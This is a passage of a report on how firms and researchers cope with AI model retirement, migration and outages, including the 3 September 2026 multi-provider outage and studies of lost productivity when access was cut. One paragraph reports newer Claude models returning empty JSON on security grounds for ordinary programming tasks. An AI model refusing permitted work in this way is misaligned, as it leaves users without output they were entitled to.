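The first job is to find every use of the model. Its name may appear in the main program, in a report that runs once a month, or in a tool bought from another firm. Anthropic lets customers download their usage by model and by API key, the credential that identifies the program making each request. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, recommends keeping an inventory of each use, with its importance, owner and fallback. Without one, a use that runs rarely may go unnoticed until it fails.

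Then the insurer runs regression tests, which check that software still does what it did before a change. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) points out that a language model can answer the same input differently each time, so a test that compares the wording could fail even if nothing had gone wrong. The insurer would instead check whether the record contains the right date and amount. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model or the prompts change, and looking for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data.

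Deciding what quality is acceptable is easier than when the insurer first built the system because, as *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) notes, the old model sets a benchmark. The insurer loses that benchmark on the retirement date unless it has saved the old model's answers.

The next step is to rewrite the prompts that failed. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how staff at the software company Tursio run a set of test tasks on the new model, use the provider's prompting guide to rewrite the prompts for tasks that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run a wider regression test and add any new failures to the original set. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. By the company's own estimate, this method cut the time to a couple of weeks, though some of the reduction may have come from experience.

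The insurer also has to recheck safety and compliance, since the new model may refuse different requests or process data in another country. In regulated work this can be the slowest step, because people may have to review the results and record why they accepted the change. Military systems may have to be certified again.

The insurer would then switch a small share of its traffic to the new model before moving the rest. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarises Microsoft's example of a fictional retailer. A trial with live traffic exposed delays that earlier tests had missed, so the retailer moved its product-page feature back to GPT-4o mini and kept only its offline work on the new model. The example illustrates how a migration can leave a firm running two models for months.

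After the switch, the insurer has to watch for faults that raise no error, such as a missing field or a reply that has become vague. If it finds one, it can return to the old model only until the retirement date. To keep that option for two weeks, it must switch at least two weeks before that date.

### Why a better model can still break software

Developers adjust prompts and surrounding code to suit a particular model's behaviour, including behaviour that was never documented. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a "behavioural specification" that a new model may interpret differently. For example, a newer model may follow an instruction more literally, exposing an ambiguity that the old model happened to resolve as the developer intended.

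The best-known early evidence concerned output format. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its code answers that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Critics pointed out that the code itself had not necessarily become worse. Even so, a program that ran the answers directly would have broken. That year Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner argued that developers needed new forms of regression testing, because prompts are brittle and models' answers vary from one run to the next.

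*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar faults among Claude models, based on a small manual test in which several models answered the same programming prompts. Functions that query databases or check logins stayed stable, but tasks involving JSON, a standard format for structured data, changed more. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. Three newer models returned empty JSON on security grounds where the older Claude Haiku 3.5 had filled it in.

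Some failures went the other way. Haiku 3.5, for example, added explanations when a task asked only for code. Sonnet 4's code for one function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. *Test Before You Deploy* treats this as a possible sign of unannounced changes by the provider, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain it.

Changes in the tone and length of a model's output can also matter. In Microsoft's fictional example, the new model's product summaries became so hedged that they could contradict the customer reviews they summarised. A replacement model may also call other programs in a different order. The API can change along with the model. Developers moving from Gemini 2.5 must adapt to stricter checks on how the model calls other software, and replace a setting that controlled how long it reasoned. Google's automatic routing does not make these changes,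 so a redirected request may still fail.

Developers would have less to test if they could predict which cases a new model will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs on open-weight models, including several Qwen and Llama versions. One sign was the difference between the probabilities the old and new models assigned to the new model's answer. On a set of programming problems, this sign scored 0.80 (higher is better) for the upgrade from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but only 0.59 for the upgrade from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. A warning sign that works for one upgrade may therefore be nearly useless for the next, so developers have to test their own cases each time.

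### How small losses compound

Small drops in reliability add up when a process has many steps. Suppose all ten steps of an automated process must succeed, and each fails independently of the others. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the rate per step falls to 97%, the whole process succeeds about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), and failed runs rise from about 10 in 100 to about 26.

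The losses can be concentrated in one step. If a new model raises the success rate of nine steps to 99.5% but lowers the tenth to 80%, because it formats one answer differently, the whole process succeeds 0.995⁹ × 0.80 of the time, or about 76%.

A fall in a step's success rate from 99% to 97% is also hard to detect in advance. A step that fails 3% of the time will pass all of 50 test cases about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need roughly 770 cases for each model. Few small firms will have that many for every step, so they may learn of the decline from their customers.

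Software can recover some of these losses by checking each answer and retrying the ones that fail. If it caught every failure and a second attempt was as likely to succeed as the first, the 97% model would complete all ten steps more than 99% of the time. But a new model that formats an answer wrongly will often do so again, and a plausible wrong answer would not trigger a retry. Human review catches more errors but takes time that the automation was meant to save.

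### What retirement does to research

Researchers who need to repeat an experiment on the original model cannot use a replacement. They first met this problem on a large scale in March 2023, when OpenAI gave users of Codex, its code-writing model, about three days' notice that access would end. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University estimated that about 100 papers had used it. After researchers protested, OpenAI let them apply for continued access. This helped those with projects under way, but the company still controlled the model.

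After a model is retired, others can still check a study's scoring and statistics if the researchers saved the model's answers. But they can't collect new answers, for instance to see whether a result depends on the exact wording of a prompt. They also can't test whether a newly discovered fault was already present in the old model, which investigators would want to know after a safety incident.

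Rerouting can also lead researchers to publish results under the wrong model's name. This could have happened to anyone who requested the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 and did not check which model answered. Researchers who can use models with published weights avoid both problems because they can keep a copy.

Studies are becoming harder to repeat, even on models that remain available. Researchers often set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers vary less between runs. Google deprecated this parameter in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026.

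### What preserving the weights changes

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models its staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic lists risks to safety and to the models' welfare among the reasons to soften the effects of retirement.

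If a company preserves a model's weights, it can withdraw the model after an incident and restore it if the fault turns out to be minor or fixable. If it deleted the weights, it could train a similar model but not recover the same one. Preserving them also lets investigators inside the company keep studying the model. This should make people somewhat readier to withdraw a model when the evidence is still unclear.

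Preserving a model's weights does not give users access to it, though. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again but has set no date. Restoring a model also takes computing capacity and up-to-date safety screening. Restoring one that had been switched off for a year would probably take longer than restoring GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never stopped running. By then, most customers would have spent time and money switching to a replacement, and they would not get either back when the model returned. Stored weights can also be stolen, which matters more if the company withdrew the model because it was dangerous.

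### Whether repeated migrations prepare users for a sudden withdrawal

Having to migrate about once a year could prepare firms for later model withdrawals. A firm that has migrated once has probably found where it uses the model, written tests and named someone responsible, all of which it could use again. Tursio's shorter second effort fits this view, as does Nagvekar's advice to treat upgrades as routine releases and always have a tested fallback available.

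The evidence on most developers is less encouraging. According to The AI Wire's summary of Microsoft's guidance, most teams have no set of tests for evaluating models. The open-source developers in *When the Model Retires* mostly changed models only after theirs had stopped working. A better measure of learning would be whether projects that had been through one retirement moved earlier at the next. Google's rerouting and Microsoft's automatic upgrades may even give developers less practice, because customers can go through a retirement without changing anything.

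Routine migration also does little to prepare developers for a provider having to withdraw several related models at once. The recommended replacement nearly always comes from the same company, so developers can usually keep the same contract and much of the same code. In a wider withdrawal, they might have to move to a competitor, and they could no longer run the old model for comparison. Saved answers would give them something to compare against, and a tested backup from a second provider would make the move easier. But as long as each retirement comes with a successor from the same company, many firms will see little reason to pay for a backup.

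## Provider outages and the simultaneous failure of 3 September 2026

Outages come without notice, so they quickly show whether a firm has a working backup. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, all had outages during the same American morning, so even a tested backup could have failed. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

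### The morning of 3 September

All times here are in UTC. New York was four hours behind, so the trouble began there at about 9:20 a.m.

Claude's errors started at about 13:23, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status entries, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 13:41. Anthropic listed the affected models as Mythos and Fable 5.1, Mythos and Fable 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6. All except Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had recovered by 15:25, and the errors ended at 16:16.

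Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, was not on the list. It had a separate fault that began shortly after 16:00, according to WIRED, and lasted 22 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Customers could therefore have used Sonnet 5 for about two and a half hours while the larger models were failing.

SpaceXAI reported problems with Grok from 13:30 until about 17:05. They affected the website, the mobile apps, the API and Grok's replies on the social network X.

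OpenAI gave two different lengths for the ChatGPT outage. A spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error, a fault in how requests reach servers, began at 14:43 and that a fix was in place by 15:17, 34 minutes later. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) shows an incident open for 117 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:55. OpenAI spent part of that time monitoring the recovery, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a later period of errors. The incident covered 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login and file uploads, and four parts of the coding tool Codex, according to The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. OpenAI's notice covered only those two products, so other firms' software could probably still reach OpenAI's models through the API.

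| Service | Start | End | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Mythos, Fable and Opus models |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Shortly after 16:00 | 22 minutes later | Sonnet 5 |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | Website, apps and API |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 (fix) or 16:55 (incident closed) | Chat app and coding tool |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | User reports only |

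Gemini may have slowed down for half an hour, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Google never confirmed a problem, and CircleID found no Gemini incident that day in Google's cloud service history. The times in the table come from the Slovenian magazine Monitor's account of what users noticed, *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

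Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all affected for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's fault to the end of Claude's. If ChatGPT's fault ended with the fix at 15:17, the overlap was 34 minutes. The length of the overlap also depends on the model. Fable 5.1 was working again by 15:25, so anyone willing to use either that model or ChatGPT was without both for at most 42 minutes.

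### Did the three failures have one cause?

The evidence for a shared cause is fairly good for Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI said that Grok had failed after an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company also apologised to the firms that rent computing capacity from it. Anthropic, one of these firms, agreed in May to use all the capacity of one Memphis data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding tool Cursor as users of a larger data centre there.

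The errors on Claude and Grok began within about seven minutes of each other. According to 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, construction work accidentally affected a power line, and the failure spread to Anthropic and Google, which both rent capacity from SpaceXAI. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and SpaceXAI's public apology did not name its partners.

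Claude's earlier recovery also fits this explanation. According to ITPro, Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could have moved requests away from Memphis, while Grok had to wait longer. The Memphis failure therefore probably caused most of Claude's disruption, although Anthropic did not confirm this.

OpenAI has no comparable connection to Memphis. Its fault began 73 minutes after Grok's, and the company gave a different cause. Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, whose failures can take down many companies at once, reported no outages that day. When a Cloudflare fault took down ChatGPT and other services in November 2025, the company acknowledged it publicly. Cloudflare announced a fix for the root cause at 9:42 a.m., and the disruption ended about two hours later (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

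Some people on X suggested that users had moved from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This is consistent with the order of events and with user reports of trouble with Gemini, which came at almost exactly the time ChatGPT was failing. But OpenAI blamed routing, and a routing error can overload servers without any extra users. In its write-up of a different outage, which lasted about 40 minutes, OpenAI said a configuration change had sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity.

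A pure overload is also less likely because ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so people arriving from Claude and Grok would have been a modest addition. However, developers running coding agents use far more computing than people who chat. Both explanations could be partly true. For example, engineers might have changed the routing to cope with rising demand and made a mistake. OpenAI's traffic records would show whether demand was unusual before 14:43, but the company's public statements gave no traffic figures.

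Coincidence is more plausible if the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause, because then only OpenAI's failure had to overlap with them by chance. If OpenAI has ten incidents a month, or one every 72 hours on average, the chance that one begins during Grok's outage of about 3.6 hours is roughly 3.6 ÷ 72, or 5%. Incidents may cluster at busy times, which would raise the chance during an American morning. With several outages a month at each provider, an overlap like this one would happen sooner or later.

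In an earlier case, on 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). ChatGPT was down for 2 hours and 44 minutes, while the other two recovered faster. Users displaced from ChatGPT could have caused the shorter failures. Perplexity could also have failed because it used other companies' models, which is a separate way for one outage to spread.

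### What users reported

Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, received more than 37,000 reports about ChatGPT at around 15:00 on 3 September, according to The National CIO Review. Pulsetic, which also collects user reports, received at most 11 an hour about the ChatGPT outage and up to 185 an hour about Claude. Pulsetic's numbers suggest that Claude's outage was much worse, but the difference may only reflect who uses the site.

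These counts measure how many people noticed a problem, knew of the site and bothered to file a report. A service with a billion users will produce more reports than a smaller one with the same fault. The counts omit software whose requests fail and customers whose requests went automatically to another model. People may also report the wrong service. Someone who cannot use ChatGPT might try Gemini, find it slow, and report both. The counts are most useful for timing, because users can notice a fault before the company posts about it.

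The companies' own severity ratings are a poor guide to damage. Pulsetic lists OpenAI's incident on 3 September as minor and Claude's as major. IsDown's *Codex & Responses API Experiencing Elevated Errors* (2025) covers a fault in December 2025 that lasted about ten hours and was also rated minor. That rating could be right if only a few requests failed, but a developer whose requests were among them would have lost more than a working day.

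News coverage said little about lost work. Monitor noted that the world had, surprisingly, kept going. It also said that programmers have to write their own code again when Claude goes down, and that Slovenes can no longer proofread texts when ChatGPT fails. People can still do both tasks without AI, but more slowly.

### How often Claude and ChatGPT fail

Claude had at least seven notable incidents between February and early September 2026, and they varied widely. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) reports that the one on 4 February lasted 35 minutes. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that errors on that model came and went for seven and a half hours on 3 March, returning after Anthropic's first attempts to fix them. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) covers a wider failure on 28 April, which also blocked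 logins to Claude Code and affected Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) covers another on 6 May.

| Date in 2026 | Time (UTC) | Length | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | 16:20–16:55 | 35 minutes | Chat app, API and Claude Code |
| 3 March | On and off | About 7.5 hours | Opus 4.6 |
| 28 April | 17:34–18:52 | 78 minutes | Chat app, API, Claude Code and Claude for Government |
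| 6 May | 15:29–16:51 | 82 minutes | Several models |
| 29 July | 19:49–22:36 | 2 hours 46 minutes | Several models |
| 24 August | 04:50–07:36 | 2 hours 46 minutes | Several models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5 |
| 3 September | 13:23–16:16 | 2 hours 53 minutes | Mythos, Fable and Opus models |

The July and August incidents lasted equally long, but they would have hurt different people. The July one happened in the late afternoon in New York (Pulsetic, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018*, 2026). The August one happened when New York was asleep and it was late morning in India (Pulsetic, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633*, 2026). Status pages can also overstate how long an outage lasted. Pulsetic lists the August incident at 3 hours and 24 minutes because Anthropic took almost an hour after the errors had stopped to close it.

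These seven incidents total about 19 hours in 211 days, or 0.4% of the time. Some Claude models had elevated errors for at least that long, since the table leaves out smaller faults. Claude was completely unavailable for less time, because some requests still succeed when errors are elevated, and some incidents affected only certain models. The government-ordered suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 lasted 19 days, about 24 times as long as all seven incidents combined.

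Research on longer records suggests that providers fail in different ways. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, Xiaoyu Chu, Sacheendra Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. They found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Failures at OpenAI were also more likely to stay within one service. Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic followed strong weekly and monthly patterns, which heavy use may help explain. The providers have since changed their models and much of their infrastructure, so these differences may no longer hold.

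Some faults also do not appear on status pages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers four years of incidents in Microsoft's cloud, treats poor-quality answers as a problem, as well as failed requests. A model that answers every request badly may look healthy on a page that tracks errors. Users may lose more than in an outage, because they keep relying on the answers.

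### How failover works

Failover can hide many of these outages from a firm's staff and customers. The insurer in the migration example uses software that calls a model to read claims. If the model returns an error or exceeds a time limit, the software waits briefly and tries again, waiting longer after each failure. After several failures, it sends requests to the next model on a list instead. Every few minutes it sends the original model a small test request, and it switches back when the tests succeed.

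The next model on the list could come from the same company, which takes little work to arrange because the contract and most of the code stay the same. On 3 September, Sonnet 5 would have covered most of Claude's outage. A customer can also reach the same model through a cloud reseller, which may avoid the developer's outage if the reseller runs the model on its own machines. A model from a competitor protects against more kinds of failure but takes more work to prepare. For a few important tasks, the last backup may be a person with a written procedure.

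Pausing between retries also helps other users. If a million programs each retry a failed request three times without pausing, the provider receives up to four million requests instead of one million while it is trying to recover.

### Where failover breaks

Failover often fails because nobody has tested it. An insurer may discover only during an outage that its backup model leaves out the claim date. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether staff can finish the same task on the backup without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers to make changes. The test can also expose missing permissions and staff who do not know how to use the backup.

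A firm can add failover to software it writes itself, but outside coding tools are harder to protect because the firm may not control which models they call. Ticong points out that these tools can stay unavailable until engineers reroute them or the original service returns.

A backup is also much less useful if it shares infrastructure with the main model. If the Memphis explanation is right, a firm that used Grok as its backup for Claude on 3 September would have had a single point of failure despite using two suppliers. According to 杨, SpaceXAI's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the spare equipment that other large operators install, so a single fault could stop a whole cluster. New managers have since pushed for more backup power and cooling, and for fuller tests before a site opens, even if this slows construction. Few customers could have learned about these risks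 from a list of AI providers.

Shared causes can greatly increase the time that two suppliers are down together. Suppose the main model and the backup each fail 0.4% of the time, or about 35 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.004 × 0.004 of the year, or about 8 minutes. But if a tenth of the failures come from a cause that hits both, they are down together for at least 3.5 hours a year. A customer choosing a backup should therefore care more about what it shares with the main model than about how reliable it is.

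The backup may also refuse most of the requests. Providers limit how many requests each account can send per minute, and an account that a firm rarely uses may have a low limit. If the insurer handles 60 claims a minute and its backup account allows 10, then 4,500 claims are waiting after 90 minutes. If the main model then returns with room for 20 extra claims a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 225 minutes, so a 90-minute outage delays claims for more than five hours. The insurer could reduce the harm by handling urgent claims first, if its software can identify them. A higher limit would also help, if the backup's supplier has enough capacity when many customers arrive at once.

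Outages are harder to recover from during long tasks. Software can resend a failed chat request, but an agent may have spent hours changing files and sending messages when its model stops. A backup model needs a record of what the agent has done and why, and a conversation history written for one provider may not work with another. If the agent sent a payment but lost the connection before the confirmation arrived, a backup that starts again could pay twice. Developers can prevent this by saving progress after each step and giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank ignores a repeat. Some faults also leave work for users afterwards. After the September incident, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their mobile devices with it again.

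### What an outage of a few hours can show

An outage is a good test of immediate dependence because it shows which tasks stop at once, which backups work and which products rely on a model their customers had never heard of. Researchers can also use it as a natural experiment on work or trading. For a firm, a short outage is an inexpensive rehearsal, provided that someone records what stopped.

An outage provides much less evidence about a longer withdrawal, mainly because users expect the service to return. In the opening example, setting up a substitute was worthwhile only after almost three days of use, so a sensible manager would not do it for a three-hour outage. Staff write something else, take lunch early or do the task the next day. Scaling up the loss from a three-hour outage to the length of a withdrawal could therefore understate the loss, because people cannot keep postponing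 work for weeks, or overstate it, because they would have time to find a substitute.

Which effect is larger depends on the work. An accountant could delay a report for an afternoon but not past the filing deadline, while a programmer might lose most of an afternoon but adapt to a competing tool within a week.

Outages are therefore also weak evidence of how many people would switch after a withdrawal. Someone who waits three hours for Claude may be loyal to it, or may know that it usually comes back the same day. The same person would have a much stronger reason to leave if Claude were withdrawn with no return date. A company that withdraws a model after a safety incident could influence this choice by saying early whether it expects to restore the model, though it may not know.

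A safety withdrawal would also affect a different mix of models. On 3 September, models failed at more than one company, but some of those companies' other models kept working, and OpenAI's API probably worked throughout. A safety withdrawal could remove a whole family of related models at one company, including the smaller one that served as the backup, while every competitor stayed available. A firm that got through the September outage by moving from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 would have no tested replacement if Anthropic withdrew both.

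## Measured effects on work and trading when AI access was cut

An outage usually ends before people have to change how they work. Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in April 2023 gave economists a longer interruption to study and let them compare Italians with people in nearby countries where the chatbot still worked. Other researchers have measured stock trading during ChatGPT outages or asked volunteers to work without AI. Most of the measured losses were modest, but much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when people relied on AI far less than they do now.

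### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block took effect the next day, a Saturday, and ended in late April after OpenAI responded to the concerns.

Three papers compare software developers in Italy with developers in similar countries, before and after the block. If output rose by 2% in Italy and 5% elsewhere, the researchers would attribute the three-percentage-point gap to the block. This method, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if the countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. All three use data from GitHub, a site where developers store and collaborate on code, because it keeps a public, time-stamped record of activity on open projects.

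Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users whose profile listed a company or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a release (a packaged version of a program that other people can install) fell by about 50% on the first two business days after AI access was cut. From the Wednesday onwards there was no detectable effect. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation were unaffected throughout.

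The 50% drop involved few people because releases are rare. Only about 2.4% of these users published one on an average day. That would normally be about 23 of the roughly 960 Italians in the group, and the block reduced that number by about a dozen.

A year later, the same two economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and recorded whether each user did any productive work on a given day. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. However, Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a bug report or request on a project), though they did this on only 1.4% of days to begin with.

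Surprisingly, less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise, but acknowledge that it may simply have distracted them. Their measure of experience is crude, since they counted anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

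*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same block over four months and reached a different result. When Italian developers lost ChatGPT, their productivity, a combined measure of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. Their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. ChatGPT raised productivity most for less experienced developers, who had done better without it in the shorter study.

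| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Five business days before the block at most, five after | Four working days before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
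| Main result | Releases down about 50% for two days, in one group | No significant overall change in output | Productivity down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Mixed | Output up about 10% for two days | Largest productivity loss |

The studies most likely disagree because they cover different lengths of time. Bonabi and colleagues point out that software work runs through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days may be too short to show a loss. A developer who loses ChatGPT on Monday may spend the week finishing code it helped write the week before. But a longer study also picks up more unrelated differences between countries. For example, 25 April is a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, and one working day is about 5% of a month's total. The 6.4% is probably the better estimate of how much these developers lost in a month without ChatGPT, but it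 is less certain than the sample size suggests.

The 6.4% loss is also an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them used it and the rest were unaffected, the users lost about 26% of their output (6.4 ÷ 0.25). If half used it, they lost about 13%. Nobody knows the true share for April 2023, so the effect on users could have been several times the average.

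### How Italians got round the block

Many Italians soon regained access to ChatGPT. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from another country, and online guides explained how to use one to reach ChatGPT. On the first working day of the block, searches for VPNs in Italy were about 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from trends elsewhere in the European Union. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by roughly a tenth that week. In 2023 the economists attributed the brief fall in releases to the time people spent finding these workarounds.

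Developers also had substitutes that didn't require a workaround. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the developer types, kept working, and so did Claude and Google's Bard, both a few weeks old. The Italian results therefore measure the loss of easy access to one chatbot, which is a smaller loss than developers would have had without any AI tools.

Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, so people probably used these workarounds mainly at home. This could explain why the 2023 paper found an effect only among users who listed an organisation. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or other chatbots could have distorted their results and concluded that neither made much difference.

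The effects may have reached beyond software. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. Both groups had the same company news, but only those in Italy had lost ChatGPT, and they issued fewer forecasts during the block. The bid-ask spread on Italian shares, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell them, also widened. It widened most for companies that few analysts followed, where each missing forecast would matter more.

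### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock exchanges record every trade to a fraction of a second, so researchers can measure the effect of even a half-hour outage on trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages that overlapped with American trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours.

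Two articles from the three researchers' university give different figures for the fall in trading volume during the outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%. Either would be a large effect for a chatbot less than a year old. The outages came on different days and at different times, and the researchers checked news reports for other services failing at the same moment, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

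According to Chong, trading volume dropped about 30 minutes after an outage began. It would have dropped at once if investors had been placing trades through ChatGPT, so they were probably using it to read and interpret information before trading. The drop was larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, and for companies owned by institutions that trade in and out of shares quickly.

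*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on small private investors. It compared trading in each company's shares during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. The final sample had about 1.6 million intervals and 2,340 companies. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%, or about four fewer trades per company in an interval that would normally have 65. The result held when the paper excluded days with company news, days with major economic announcements and outages shorter than 30 minutes.

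Neither study had data on who was using ChatGPT, so both use the fall in trading as evidence of its use. Some investors will have switched to another chatbot during an outage, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of losing all such tools. Professionals had more alternatives. Cheng told Lee that big financial institutions usually have several models available, and that fears of a market shutdown when one tool fails are therefore unwarranted.

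Less trading is not necessarily a loss. An investor who buys shares two hours late may lose nothing, and one who skips a bad trade because of the outage is better off. He found that buying and selling became slightly cheaper during outages, with quoted bid-ask spreads about 2.5% narrower, and that prices swung about 9% less. His explanation is that ChatGPT gives many private investors similar answers at the same time, so they overreact together.

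Other results point the other way. Cheng and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved how well share prices reflected companies' prospects over the longer run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices took longer to absorb information during outages, and spreads widened in the Italian data but narrowed in He's. These results can all be true, because a few hours without ChatGPT may mostly remove hasty trades, while four weeks without it may also reduce the analysis available to the market. The studies show that many investors relied on ChatGPT within its first year, but the fall in trading volume can't be converted into a cost.

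### Coding tools that do more of the work

In April 2023, developers typically asked ChatGPT questions and copied the answers. They now also give whole tasks to coding agents, which edit files and run programs with little supervision. There are few direct measurements of what happens when these agents become unavailable, so the best evidence comes from studies of what developers gained by adopting them.

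*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with code-completion tools, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But the gains shrank as the work got closer to finished software. The 180% increase in commits came with only a 50% increase in the number of projects and a 30% increase at a later stage.

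Those figures imply that if the tools disappeared and developers returned to their old output, commits would fall by 64% (from 2.8 times the original level to 1), projects by a third (from 1.5 to 1), and the last measure by 23% (from 1.3 to 1). Counting commits after a withdrawal would therefore greatly overstate the damage. Even the 23% is several times the 6.4% from Italy, though, and developers who have lost practice might not return to their old output straight away.

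METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran experiments that came close to deliberately withdrawing AI. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In an experiment that began that August with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first group and 4% for new recruits. Both of these later estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

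If the 18% estimate were right, a task that takes 8.2 hours with AI would take 10 hours without it, so withdrawing the tools would make the work take about 22% longer. But METR considers the estimate unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another did not finish any of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

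Because of these refusals, the experiment missed the tasks and developers that losing AI would affect most. In a real withdrawal, nobody could opt out. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away, so not every refusal shows dependence on AI. Developers' own claims of very large savings also warrant some scepticism, since METR had found such estimates unreliable in its first experiment.

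### Working without AI for several days

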